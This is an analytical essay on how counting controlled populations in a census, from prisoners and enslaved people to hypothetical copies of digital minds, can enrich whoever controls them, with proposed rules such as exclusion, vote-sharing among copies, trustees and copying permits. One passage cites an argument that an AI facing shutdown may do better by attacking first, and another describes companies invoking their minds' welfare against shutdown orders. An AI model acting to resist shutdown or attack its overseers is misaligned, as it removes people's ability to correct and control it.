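Once a prison is open, the local legislator has a reason to protect it. Thorpe found that rural legislators in California, New York and Washington with prisons in their districts backed harsher policies. The study compared data on state, federal and private prisons from 2000 to 2010 with legislators' votes on reforming sentences for nonviolent crimes.

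The effect was largest among Democrats, since most Republicans opposed the reforms whatever district they represented. Thorpe told Marema in *The Politics of Prisons* that, in the model of votes on New York's drug laws, a rural Democrat had about a 40 percent chance of opposing reform in a district with no prisons and about a 90 percent chance in a district with the most. The effect was weakest in Washington, which had few prisons.

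This is strong evidence that prisons and votes are correlated. Thorpe controlled for ideology and compared otherwise similar rural districts, but acknowledged that it is very difficult to separate the effect of prisons completely from that of rural conservatism. Places that already favored harsh punishment may also have been more willing to accept a prison.

Thorpe's findings suggest that legislators were mainly protecting jobs rather than the count. The inmates of three prisons holding 1,200 each would make up 9 percent of a state house district of 40,000 people. In a shrinking rural area, that could save a legislator from having to take in unfamiliar territory, or even from losing the district in a merger. The inmates would add just as much to a city district's count, but Thorpe found no similar link between prisons and votes among metropolitan legislators, which Thorpe attributes to cities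 having other employers. However, city legislators may also hear more often from prisoners' families, which could hide an effect of the count.

Prison jobs can influence votes even when a prison does little for the local economy. In *Perverse Politics* (2015), Thorpe argues that prisons tend to drive away other industries, which leaves a town more dependent on its prison. The article concludes that representatives have strong reasons to protect rural prisons "regardless of their actual economic impact."

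Individual cases are hard to interpret for the same reason. In June 2004 New York's senate and assembly failed to agree on how to reform the state's severe drug laws. The assembly wanted to shorten a broad range of sentences, while the senate wanted to shorten only the most extreme ones. Prison Legal News' *Prison Town Legislators Represent Prisoners' Interests* suggests that the census rule may have distorted the debate, and examines the district of Michael Nozzolio, a senate negotiator who chaired the crime committee. A legislator in Nozzolio's position could have opposed broader cuts to keep up his district's population count, to protect guards' jobs, or simply because he favored long sentences.

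The link between prisons and votes is therefore well supported, while the count is only a plausible part of the reason for it.

### What parties do with prisoners they already have

The count most clearly affects the people who draw the maps. In a 2012 study of state senate districts after the 1990 and 2000 censuses, the political scientist Jason Kelly found that parties put prisoners into districts they were already sure to win. A party that gained control of redistricting shifted about 5,000 prisoners this way on average, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2012).

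The American Prospect's *Gerrymandering 101* explains why this helps. Prisoners count toward a safe district's population without voting there, so the party can move some of its own voters from that district into a close one next door. Suppose a safe district must have 40,000 people. If 2,000 of them are prisoners, it needs only 38,000 free residents, and mapmakers can move a neighborhood of 2,000 that favors the party into the close district. That could add several hundred votes to the party's total there.

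The Washington Times (2012) quotes Kelly as finding "overwhelming evidence" that mapmakers take groups of non-voters into account. This is the only case where the evidence shows that people in power changed their behavior because the count included a controlled population. But they didn't need more prisoners, because redrawing a boundary is much cheaper than imprisoning someone.

Recent changes in where prisoners are counted make it possible to test the effect on legislators' votes as well. When Thorpe collected the data, all three states counted prisoners at the prison for districting. All three now count most state prisoners at their home addresses, but the prisons still employ guards in the same towns. If rural Democrats with prisons in their districts oppose reform as strongly as before, jobs are probably the reason. If their opposition has weakened more than that of similar legislators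 in states that kept the old count, the count probably mattered too.

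## How digital minds could be counted to the credit of their owners

A company that runs an AI system can start another instance, or running copy, within minutes. If governments ever counted instances as people, companies could raise the count much faster than any slaveholder or prison town.

No government today counts digital minds to the credit of their owners. The census counts no AI systems, and no state gains a House seat or an electoral vote from the AI instances running there. The question would arise only if some digital minds had interests that matter morally, and if institutions gave out votes, seats or money according to the number of such minds. But a controller could gain even if the minds had no interests, because a legislature that counted 30 million instances by mistake would move as many seats as one that counted them correctly.

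Experts disagree about whether any current system has such interests. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), the Oxford researchers Bostrom and Shulman thought the answer was not obvious, and noted that many popular theories allow for some moral status in existing systems. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that even a conscious AI system would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood. The AI company Anthropic calls its own model's moral status "deeply uncertain," according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

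### The law in late 2026

AI systems have no rights or duties of their own under U.S. law. Legislators in twelve states have introduced bills to keep it that way, and four states have enacted them: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026 (AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reviews them all). Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars government bodies from granting or recognizing legal personhood in AI, which it lists alongside weather, plants and bodies of water. Under Tennessee's law, the word "person" in the state code does not include AI, software or machines. The state House passed it 93 to 2, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) explains that the sponsors were worried partly about chatbots put forward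 as election candidates in Wyoming and abroad.

More bans may follow. A Democratic legislator in Kentucky is proposing one (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Ohio has a bill too, but its legislature will probably not pass any AI rules before the end of the year, according to a November report (Trau 2026, *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*). By contrast, a proposed Delaware law would let AI agents manage businesses (Quinn 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

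None of these laws directly settles who counts toward seats. The census leaves out corporations, which are legal persons, but it counted enslaved people, who had almost no legal rights, at three-fifths for apportionment. A state can't decide whom the federal government counts, because the U.S. Constitution sets the standard as the "whole number of persons." The bans would matter more for a state's own elections, districts and benefits.

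### Votes from minds built to agree

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) begin with how fast software can reproduce. Anyone with the hardware can copy a digital mind exactly and keep buying more hardware as long as the copies earn enough to pay for it. Population growth that would take humans centuries could then happen within a fraction of one human lifetime. If these minds had equal political rights, they would soon be an enormous majority, and democratic principles would entitle them to control the government, including taxes, benefits and property rules.

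If the minds formed their own opinions, humans would lose their majority, but no controller would necessarily gain. A controller gains when it can decide what the minds want. Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem by imagining humans who can duplicate themselves. Without new constitutional rules, they write, whoever could pay for the most "voting-clones" could win an election. In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce loyal supporters for any cause, society has to either change one person, one vote or restrict the making of such minds.

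Whether copies vote together depends on what they want. Copies of a mind that wants to get rich may become rivals, because each wants the riches for itself, but copies of a mind that wants a certain party to win all want the same outcome. A company could therefore build one loyal supporter and copy it into a voting bloc. The secret ballot and the laws against bribing or threatening voters would not prevent this, since the company would not need to bribe or threaten copies that already agreed with it.

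If a candidate is about to lose by 2.6 million votes to 2.4 million, a supporter could reverse the result by adding 200,001 instances of a digital mind to the electorate. If each instance costs $50 to run for long enough to register and vote, this would cost about $10 million. A slaveholder shared the benefit of the three-fifths count with every other voter in the state, including political opponents, but this supporter would control every vote they paid for.

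An article in AI Frontiers gives the same warning about a company that creates large numbers of digital "persons" who can vote, and suggests that banning AI voting would address this risk better than denying AIs all legal status. The article adds that voting might teach AI agents human norms of civic duty, but this seems unlikely to work if the company that builds the agents also chooses their politics.

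Even sincere copies are a problem for the theory of voting. If an election pools independent judgments, a million copies that reason identically add little more than one does. But if it adds up preferences, and each copy really has a preference, it is harder to say why the copies should not all count.

### Seats for the place where instances run

Instances could also bring political power without voting, as enslaved people did. Suppose two states have 10 million people each, and one of them hosts 30 million instances that cannot vote. The census counts each instance as a fraction k of a person. In millions, the host state's share of the seats is

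(10 + 30k) / (20 + 30k)

If instances are not counted, each state gets half the seats. The host state gets 80 percent if each instance counts as a full person, 74 percent if each counts as three-fifths of a person and 57 percent if each counts as a tenth. In a legislature of 100 seats, the full count moves 30 seats to the host state and gives each of its human voters four times the weight of a voter in the other state.

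A count of one-tenth leaves the two states fairly close, but the host state can add instances. The table shows its share of the seats as the number of instances grows.

| How much each instance counts | 30 million instances | 300 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 3/5 | 74% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1/10 | 57% | 80% | 97% |
| 1/100 | 51% | 57% | 80% |

The count depends on the number of instances multiplied by the fraction each one counts for, so running ten times as many instances cancels the effect of counting each as one-tenth of a person. For any fixed fraction k above zero, the host state can reach 80 percent by running 30 million divided by k instances. A smaller fraction makes the seats more expensive, because the state needs hardware and electricity for the extra copies. But if the cost of running an instance later falls to a tenth of what it was, counting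 each instance as one-tenth no longer provides that protection.

The other state could respond by running instances of its own. If it matched the host state's 30 million, each would again have half the seats, and both would be paying for computers that had no effect on the result.

Liability law has a similar problem to a fixed discount, because it can also depend on a count that the owner controls. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studied proposals to give AI entities legal personhood (abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). A government might require each entity to hold a minimum amount of money to pay for harm it causes. But creating an entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can make the requirement ineffective by splitting its business among many entities with little money in each.

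### Payments per mind

Controllers could receive money more directly. Shulman and Bostrom expect that competition from digital minds could push wages down to the cost of running a digital mind, which may be too little for a human to live on. Many people propose a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, for a future in which AI takes most jobs. If digital minds had an equal claim to it and kept multiplying, the government would run out of money, or the payment would fall below what a human needs, toward what a digital mind needs.

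They focus mainly on competition between humans and digital minds for the money. But an instance may have no bank account, so its owner or a trustee might collect the payment. Suppose a government divides $200 billion a year equally among 20 million humans and all existing instances, and each instance costs its owner $500 a year to run.

| Instances | Payment to each human or instance | Total paid to humans | Owners' profit from the payments |
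|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $200 billion | None |
| 30 million | $4,000 | $80 billion | $105 billion |
| 69 million | $2,240 | $45 billion | $121 billion |
| 380 million | $500 | $10 billion | None |

A single owner would stop at about 69 million instances, where its profit is highest. Competing owners would keep adding instances until the payment just covered the cost of running one, which would happen at 380 million instances, with each human getting $500. The payment in the second row is eight times the cost of running an instance, whereas colonial Virginia's land reward was only about 2 percent of the cost of bringing a servant over.

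*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a reply written for the research firm Arb Research, argues that fairness does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits to people who need more support, and few people consider this unfair. If humans need more to survive than digital minds do, a government could pay humans more without discriminating unjustly.

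This is a good answer to the claim that equality would force humans below subsistence, but the money can still run out. If each human needs $8,000 and each instance $500, paying the humans first takes $160 billion, and the remaining $40 billion covers 80 million instances. Beyond that number, the government must turn new instances away or cut someone's payment. Owners would no longer profit from the payments themselves, but taxpayers would cover the running costs of minds whose work the owners could still sell.

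### Appeals to the welfare of the minds a company runs

A controller could also use the number of its minds as an argument, even without an official count. A company facing a limit on electricity, a new tax or an order to shut down could say that its servers contained more welfare than the town that wanted the power. Shulman and Bostrom write that if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, that would be a powerful reason to favor them when energy is scarce.

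"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human. A digital mind might qualify because it runs thousands of times faster than a brain and so lives through more in a year, or because it enjoys pleasures more intense than any human can feel. On theories that equate well-being with getting what one wants, its designer could give it wishes that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

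Shulman and Bostrom also list fast copying as a way to become a super-beneficiary, but the Arb Research reply objects that this confuses total welfare with efficiency. A larger number of minds may have more welfare in total without any of them using resources more efficiently. If a company's minds need as much electricity as humans do for the same amount of welfare, running more of them is no reason to take power from the town. Their number would still count against shutting them down, since ending a million lives is worse than ending one.

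Even if the company is right about the welfare, it may be a poor representative of the minds. Daniel Dulany's test for virtual representation was whether a law that hurts people without a vote also hurts those who speak for them. The company would pass this test on some questions and fail it on others. A power cut would hurt both the company and its minds, but the company could gain from deleting them. Shulman and Bostrom expect owners to face economic pressure to erase "obsolete" minds often and reuse the hardware for newer ones, which could mean huge numbers of short lives. The company would also have a reason to oppose any rule that let its minds refuse work.

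### Where the comparison with slavery and prisons breaks down

Counting enslaved people, prisoners or digital minds can reward the people who control them. But the incentive to add more would be much stronger with digital minds. Leonidas Spratt's plan to gain representation would have required importing 12.7 million captives, while a state would need only computers and power to run as many digital minds.

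Suppose an instance cost $10 a year to run and counted as one person. At about 761,000 people per House seat, an extra seat would cost roughly $7.6 million a year. If the census counted instances wherever they were on Census Day, as it counts people in jail, a company could start 761,000 instances that morning and delete them at night for about $21,000. Its state would keep the seat for ten years. The usual-residence test might not prevent this, because an instance that existed for only one day, in Virginia, would have spent all its time there.

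AI companies would have business reasons to run millions of instances, just as planters wanted labor and prison towns wanted jobs. Counting those instances would move power to the host state even if companies didn't run them mainly to gain seats.

The rule would also determine who benefits. Seats would benefit all the voters of the host state, much as the three-fifths count did, and the company would gain only if those voters were on its side. Payments would go to the owner, as land went to importers in Virginia. Votes would benefit whoever shaped the minds' opinions, which might be neither the owner nor the host state. Zucca, quoted on Legal Theory Blog, points out that when many AI entities share one model, a flaw in that model can make all of them do harm at once. A political bias in the model could likewise affect them all, giving its developer influence over the votes of instances owned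 by thousands of other firms.

Census takers could count enslaved people and prisoners as separate individuals, but it is unclear what counts as one digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. Suppose the 30 million instances in the example are identical. If the census counts distinct persons, they might add only one person to the host state, which would then have barely more than half the seats. If it counts each run, the host state gets 80 percent. A rule based on experience could count one instance that ran a thousand times faster as a thousand. If only distinct minds counted, a controller could raise the count by making each copy slightly different.

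Hoel and Aguirre see the "swarm-like nature" of today's leading systems as another reason to doubt that they are suited to personhood. The same model may handle millions of conversations at once, and it isn't clear whether that makes one mind, millions or none.

The location of a digital mind is just as unclear. A prisoner has a last address before prison, even if the records are poor. An instance might run on a server in Virginia for a company in California while it works for a customer in Ohio, and the company could move it to another state in seconds. Counting it at the server would favor states with data centers, and counting it at the company's headquarters would favor the very few states where such companies are based. Counting it in the customer's state would change the states' shares much less, since every state has customers.

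### The mistake of leaving out minds that matter

Enslaved people and prisoners plainly had interests, however the law or the census treated them. Digital minds may or may not have interests, so a government could make either of two mistakes. It could count systems that feel and want nothing, which would give their controllers power and benefit no one else, or it could ignore minds that do have interests. Copying would make both mistakes larger. If a system can suffer and a company runs 30 million instances of it, 30 million minds may be suffering.

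Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring such interests could be a moral catastrophe, and ask whether favoring humans over similar digital minds would resemble racial supremacy. They propose that two beings with the same abilities and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. The Arb Research reply points out that this principle is weaker than it sounds, because someone who believes that only biological brains can be conscious could accept it and still give digital minds no rights.

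Leaving a mind out of apportionment is much less serious than denying that it has interests. If digital minds had no independent vote, leaving them out of the count would take nothing from them and would keep their controllers from gaining seats, as leaving out enslaved people would have done with slaveholders. But it wouldn't protect the minds, just as Gouverneur Morris's amendment wouldn't have freed anyone. If some digital minds formed political opinions that no controller had chosen, keeping them from voting would deprive them of a real means of defending themselves.

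Some of the state bills treat these questions as one. Missouri's bill, summarized in *HB 1746 -- Artificial Intelligence*, would deny AI systems every form of legal personhood and also declare them non-sentient for all purposes of state law. Supporters of such bills reasonably worry that companies will use AI to escape blame for harm. But as *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues, existing law can already hold several parties responsible for the same harm, and a statute can't change whether a system is conscious. The Regulatory Review calls the bans permanent, but a later legislature could repeal them. Utah's law also denies personhood to animals, which states still protect from cruelty, so it seems to leave room for some protection of AI systems. Missouri's bill would leave less room, since it would be hard to justify a law against cruelty to something the state had declared unable to feel.

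## Rules that would stop a counted population from enriching its controller

Suppose two states have 10 million people each and share 100 seats, and one also hosts 30 million instances of digital minds that cannot vote. Counting each instance as a person would give the host state 80 seats instead of 50. A legislature could prevent this by changing whom it counts, who votes, who gets paid or who may make copies. A good rule would deny the controller its gain and still protect whatever interests the minds have. Officials would need a way to check compliance, and someone would need a reason to enforce the rule against those who profit.

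### Leaving controlled minds out of the count

The simplest rule is to leave a mind out of the population base until it has a vote that no controller directs. Gouverneur Morris proposed leaving out enslaved people in 1787 and lost, but Alabama and Mississippi later left them out when apportioning their own legislatures. Several states now leave some prisoners out of every district's population count. Under this rule, each state in the example gets 50 seats, and the host state stays at 50 however many instances it adds, so the census would not have to count them.

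The rule must apply only to controlled populations. If it covered everyone without a vote, it would also exclude children from the count, even though nobody acquires large numbers of children to gain seats.

Deciding which minds are independent is harder. Shulman and Bostrom point out that programmers may have no neutral default when they build a mind, so they have to choose its preferences. If independence meant that nobody had shaped a mind's opinions, no digital mind would qualify. A court could more easily check whether the company can delete the mind, retrain it or stop it from moving to another company's servers. But a mind free from that control could still vote for its maker's party because its maker built it to do so.

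Even if all 30 million instances really were free and could vote, their numbers would still give the host state 80 seats and make its human residents a minority there.

The main objection to leaving digital minds out of the count is that a legislator with no digital constituents has less reason to care about them. But counting people who cannot vote has often done little to help them, and the seats added for enslaved people went mostly to defenders of slavery. Digital minds that matter morally need protection from some other source. Bostrom and Shulman suggest an equivalent of child protection services for minds inside computers. For now, they want the largest AI organizations to appoint someone to represent those minds' interests. An employee is poorly placed to restrain an employer, and Bostrom and Shulman expect oversight to need more independence over time and eventually government regulation.

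### Counting them somewhere else

States that reallocate prisoners count them at their home address instead of at the prison. An instance has no earlier home, so the nearest equivalent is probably the state of the customer it works for. If the work is split evenly between customers in the two states, each state adds 15 million to its base and gets 50 seats. If 60 percent is for customers in the host state, that state gets 56 seats.

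The census could also divide the instances among the states in proportion to their human populations. Every state's count would then grow by the same percentage and no seats would move, so leaving the instances out would achieve the same result with less work. Any other division would give some state extra seats.

Assigning digital minds to their customers' locations looks worse than leaving them out of the count. A prisoner's old neighbors have ties to him, but a customer in Ohio has none to an instance that spent four minutes checking a tax return. The company would also hold the records of its customers' locations, and it could route work through a billing office in whichever state it wanted to help.

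### India's frozen seats

India has tried a third way of changing the count, which is to keep using an old census. Its constitution gives each state seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, in proportion to population. A 1976 amendment fixed each state's number of seats by the 1971 census until the first census after 2000, and a 2001 amendment extended the freeze until the first census after 2026. Surya and Sriram (2026), in *Issues for Consideration*, a briefing for the Indian research group PRS, explain that the aim was to encourage state governments to limit population growth. Without a freeze, a state that succeeded would lose seats to states that did not.

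The two researchers also calculated how many seats some of the larger states would have if India used the 2011 census.

| State | Seats now | Share by population, house about the same size | Share by population, house 50% larger | Present share, house 50% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 80 | 89 | 133 | 120 |
| Bihar | 40 | 46 | 69 | 60 |
| Rajasthan | 25 | 30 | 46 | 37 or 38 |
| Tamil Nadu | 39 | 32 | 48 | 58 or 59 |
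| Kerala | 20 | 15 | 22 | 30 |

The last column shows each state's present seats multiplied by one and a half. Based on the 2011 census, a member from Tamil Nadu represents about 1.85 million people and one from Uttar Pradesh about 2.5 million, so a resident of Uttar Pradesh has about three-quarters as much representation as a resident of Tamil Nadu. Births fell in much of the world without any freeze, so it is hard to know whether India's freeze helped to limit population growth.

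In April 2026 the Indian government proposed enlarging the lower house and dividing its seats among the states by the 2011 census. The bills did not get enough votes, so the freeze stayed in force, as Swapnil Tripathi of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy explains. The government then offered a compromise that gives every state 50 percent more seats, which keeps each state's share the same. *Landmark delimitation Bills pass after pitched debates, reshaping India’s electoral map* (Mohan 2026) reports that the lower house passed it on December 1 by 363 votes to 166. The upper house followed two days later, passing the constitutional amendment by 177 votes to 65. At least half the state legislatures must still ratify the amendment, according to Outlook India's *Women’s Reservation Package Moves To States After Parliament Clears Bills*.

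Sam writes in *From Population-Based Redistribution To 50% Seat Hike* that the compromise would protect the states' shares until 2051. India would then have divided its seats among the states for 75 years using a census that was five years old at the start. States that would lose seats when a freeze ends have a strong reason to extend it, and in India such states have now won two extensions in parliament.

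A freeze would hold the host state at 50 seats if the legislature adopted it before the instances arrived. If the legislature adopted it after counting them, the host state would keep 80 seats even if the company later deleted every instance. Announcing a freeze in advance would start a race to create minds before the deadline. A freeze would also ignore changes in the human population. If 2 million people moved from the host state to the other state, the host state would keep all its seats, although its fair share would have fallen to 40.

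Someone also has to choose which census to use. Surya and Sriram warned that the April amendment would have let parliament choose it by a simple majority, which the government of the day normally has. For digital minds, a legislature could avoid most of these problems by continuing to count humans every ten years and freezing only the number of instances at zero, which amounts to leaving digital minds out of the count.

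### Cutting the host state's own count

The Reduction Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment is a harsher option. Suppose 7 million of the host state's 10 million people are adult citizens, and the law treats each of the 30 million instances as an adult whom the state keeps from voting. The state then has a base of 40 million and bars 30 million of its 37 million potential voters. Multiplying the base by 7/37, the share still allowed to vote, leaves about 7.6 million. The host state gets 43 seats, seven fewer than if it had no instances.

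The loss comes from the state's children, who make up 3 million of its humans. The formula treats every instance as an adult, so it removes more from the base than the instances added. The host state would therefore have some reason to turn data centers away or to give the minds a vote. Giving them a vote would restore all 80 seats. That would greatly benefit a company whose instances already agree with it, because the clause relies on people using the vote for themselves once they have it.

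A cut also affects voters who own no instances and may dislike the company. They share in the extra seats the state gets when the instances count, so losing those seats is not unfair to them, but taking seven more seems harder to justify.

Making the cut automatic would remove one obstacle that has kept Congress from applying the Reduction Clause. For decades, each House apportionment has taken effect by formula without a new vote in Congress, and a cut written into that formula could take effect the same way. Officials would still need to know how many minds the state kept from voting, and the census has never produced a usable figure even for humans.

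### One vote for all the copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share a single vote with them. Someone with n copies would cast a vote worth 1/(n + 1), and so would each copy. The supporter who added 200,001 loyal copies to reverse an election would gain nothing, because they would all share the supporter's one vote. A company has no vote to share, so its copies would have none either. If the census used the same weights, the two states would have 50 seats each.

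Dividing one vote equally among a creator and its copies removes the incentive for mass copying without anyone examining a mind's opinions. Election officials would need a reliable record of who copied whom, including copies of copies, and a rule for slightly altered copies. They would also have to watch for rich supporters who pay a human voter to be the official creator of 99 loyal copies, which would then control 99 percent of that voter's ballot. Laws against buying votes could cover this, but prosecutors would have to prove the deal.

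Under this rule, a copy that had spent twenty years in another city and come to disagree with its creator about everything would still hold only a tiny fraction of a vote because of how it began. Shulman and Bostrom reply that people would accept such a limit if humans could copy themselves, so applying it to digital minds is not prejudice against machines. That is a better answer to the charge of discrimination than to the copy's complaint that its vote ignores how much it has changed. A legislature could let a copy earn a full vote after years of living independently, much as immigrants do through naturalization, and limit how many copies qualify each year.

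Bostrom and Shulman also consider giving weaker political rights to copies made by illegal mass replication, to reduce both the incentive to make them and the consequences. The rule requires a law on copying and would not apply to lawful copies. If 20 million of the host state's instances were illegal and the census left them out, the other 10 million would still give it 67 seats.

Punishing the copy for its creator's crime seems to conflict with Bostrom and Shulman's principle that how a mind came to exist makes no difference to its moral status. They answer that equal status does not always require equal treatment, and that preventing someone from manufacturing an electorate is a strong enough reason to treat the copy differently. Punishing the creator too would be fairer, and probably more effective because, as they note, a mind built to sacrifice itself for a cause has little fear of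 personal punishment.

### Shares that cannot vote and firms that appoint voters

Company law dealt with controlled votes long ago. Suppose a company has 100 shares with one vote each, and its managers use company money to buy 40 of them through a subsidiary they control. The managers could then vote those 40 shares to keep their own jobs. If all 100 votes were cast, the other owners would need 51 of the remaining 60 to remove them.

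Section 160(c) of Delaware's corporation law prevents this. If a company holds, directly or indirectly, most of the voting shares in another corporation, that corporation's shares in the parent cannot be voted or counted toward a quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be represented for a meeting to act. With those shares excluded, the other owners need only 31 of 60 votes. Applying the rule to digital minds would exclude controlled instances from both the electorate and the population base, and each state would have 50 seats.

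The Delaware rule depends on who controls a share, not on the kind of share. If the subsidiary sells its 40 shares to an outsider, the outsider can vote them. Under a similar rule, a digital mind that left its controller would gain a vote and be counted, without a new law on the status of AI.

The rule's weak point is the definition of control. A parent company with 49 percent of a subsidiary's votes may still run it in practice. In *Speiser v. Baker* (1987), the Delaware Court of Chancery had to look past the voting percentages because two companies had arranged their holdings to stay outside the literal majority test. Influence over an AI model is harder to measure than a majority of shares. An AI company could hand its instances to a friendly foundation, or sell them to thousands of customers while still deciding how to train the model they all run on.

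Unlike a share, a mind may also have interests, so it could lose something when it cannot vote. But a vote that the controller directs does little to protect the mind. The Delaware approach withholds the vote only while the control lasts, though it gives the controller no reason to release the mind.

The City of London, the small financial district with its own local government, does almost the opposite. Under a 2002 law, firms with premises there appoint voters for local elections according to the size of their workforce. A firm with fewer than ten workers appoints one voter, a firm with ten to fifty appoints one for every five workers, and a larger firm appoints ten plus one for every fifty workers beyond the first fifty. Workers count even if they may not vote, and the firm chooses its voters from those who are eligible.

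The City defends this because hundreds of thousands of people work there and fewer than 10,000 live there. The appointed voters are also people with their own opinions who vote in secret, so they can vote against the firm's wishes. Loyal copies would not provide that safeguard. If instances counted as workers, a company with 30 million of them could appoint about 600,000 voters.

The sliding scale limits large firms' voting power but gives them a reason to split up. A firm with 5,000 workers appoints 109 voters, but the same workers divided equally among a hundred firms would appoint 1,000 in total. Rent discourages this in London, since each firm needs premises in the City. An AI company could divide its instances among shell companies much more cheaply if the law did not require offices.

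### Paying the mind instead of its owner

Besides gaining votes and seats, owners could collect a basic income meant for the digital minds they own. In the earlier example, each of the 30 million instances brings in $4,000 a year and costs $500 to run. The government could instead pay the mind directly or pay an independent trustee who must spend the money on the mind. Similarly, when people cannot manage their own benefits, the U.S. Social Security Administration pays a representative, which is sometimes the institution where the person lives.

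The owner could get the money back by charging the trustee $4,000 for computing that costs $500. To prevent this, the trustee would need the power to move the mind to a cheaper host, or the government would have to cap the charge. With a $500 cap, each mind would keep $3,500 and the owners would make nothing from the payments. But the humans would still receive $4,000 each instead of $10,000. Separate funds for humans and digital minds would fix that, because extra copies would then reduce only the payments to digital minds.

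Trustees cost money and can become too friendly with the companies they deal with. The alternative is to let the minds defend themselves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, proposes giving some AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, mainly to keep humans safe. An AI that humans can switch off at any time, and that has no lawful way to pursue its goals, may do better by attacking first. Humans who expect this have a reason to attack first as well. If both sides can gain from many future trades with each other, they have more to lose from a conflict.

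These rights would also weaken the controller, who would earn much less from an instance that could keep its wages and hire another host. The recent state laws against AI personhood would be an obstacle, since owning property and suing normally require legal personhood.

A company might respond by building minds that gladly sign everything over to it. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is unreliable protection here, because a single very compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Courts already refuse to enforce some agreements that people make freely, such as selling themselves into slavery, and they could refuse to enforce these contracts too. Inspectors would first have to find the contracts, because minds content with the terms wouldn't report them.

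Economic rights do not affect how seats are apportioned. After emancipation, Black southerners could own property and make contracts, at least in law, while white voters gained the representation that came from counting Black southerners in full. If the census counted 30 million instances that had bank accounts but no votes, the host state would still get 80 seats.

### Bonds, permits and charges for copying

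Limiting the number of copies would reduce the votes, seats and money their controller could gain. Shulman and Bostrom suggest two ways to do this by imagining that people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. They argue that society would restrict this before it bankrupted the welfare system. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or apply for one of a fixed number of permits. Governments have used both tools for other purposes. In the 1820s New York made ship captains give security against the cost of supporting poor immigrants, and many countries limit fishing by quota.

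A bond would change little if the company could get it back by deleting the instances. Suppose an instance costs $10 a year and the company must deposit ten years' costs, or $100. The 761,000 instances needed for a House seat would require $76 million. If the company deleted them the next day and got its money back, the bond would cost it only about $10,000 in interest at 5 percent, and the company would have a reason to delete them quickly. The deposit should stay with the mind and pay for its upkeep, even if the company that made it goes bankrupt.

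Permits limit the number of instances directly. With a limit of 1 million, the host state would get 52 seats even if each instance counted as a full person. The limit stays the same however much each mind counts or costs to run, so a controller with cheaper computers couldn't get around it by running more minds, as it could with a fractional count.

Critics could call a quota on copying a violation of reproductive freedom, and for humans it would be. Copying differs because one mind could double the population in an afternoon and leave others to bear the consequences. A more practical worry is that large companies would obtain most of the permits and use them to keep out competitors. Auctioning the permits and limiting how many each owner can hold would help. The quota would also have to cover every country whose instances could claim money or votes, or companies would make the copies abroad.

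The last option charges a controller for each mind it claims, as the 1787 bargain tied seats to direct taxes. That link failed largely because Congress almost never levied the taxes, so this charge would have to be due every year without a new vote. The amount is also hard to set. With n million fully counted instances, the host state gains 50n/(20 + n) seats. If a seat is worth $1 billion a year to those who gain it, the following charges would cancel the benefit.

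| Instances | Extra seats | Charge per instance that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.4 | $2,381 |
| 30 million | 30 | $1,000 |
| 300 million | 47 | $156 |

A flat charge of $1,000 per instance would make the first million a bargain, since the controller would pay $1 billion for seats worth $2.4 billion. No one knows what a seat is actually worth, and a company that valued power more than money would pay the charge anyway. Even a perfectly calculated charge would amount to selling representation at a fair price. A charge makes more sense for offsetting cash payments, whose value is known, but it would be simpler for the government not to pay the owner.

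### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Does the controller gain? | Are the minds' interests protected? | Can officials check it? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave controlled minds out | No | Only by other laws | Easily, except for claims of independence | The census agency |
| Count them in customers' states | Sometimes | Weakly | Only with company records | The census agency |
| Freeze the base | Not if the freeze comes first | Only by other laws | Easily | States that the freeze favors |
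| Cut the host state's base | No, unless loyal minds get the vote | Somewhat, by encouraging votes | With difficulty | Nobody has so far |
| Share one vote among copies | No | Barely | Only with copying records | Election officials |
| Limit illegal copies | Yes, from legal ones | No | Only with inspections | Prosecutors |
| Suspend controlled votes | No | Only after release | If the law defines control well | Rival voters, in court |
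| Pay a trustee | Not if charges are limited | Yes | By audit | The trustee |
| Give minds economic rights | Less | Yes, if they want to use them | In court | The minds themselves |
| Require bonds or permits | Up to the limit | Bonds help | Only with inspections | A licensing agency |
| Charge for each mind | Not if the charge is high enough | No, it may encourage deletion | Only with a count of minds | The tax agency |

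For allocating seats, the best of these rules is to exclude controlled minds, and the Delaware approach improves it by giving a mind a way to be counted. Exclusion is also the only rule besides a freeze that spares officials from counting instances. Counting them would be hard, because officials couldn't tell from a data center's electricity bill whether it runs 30 million small minds or 3 million large ones. For allocating money, a trustee, a limit on hosting charges and a separate fund would do more good than exclusion, since a mind left out of a payment may need it. Permits are the strongest protection against sheer numbers, but they require the most intrusive enforcement.

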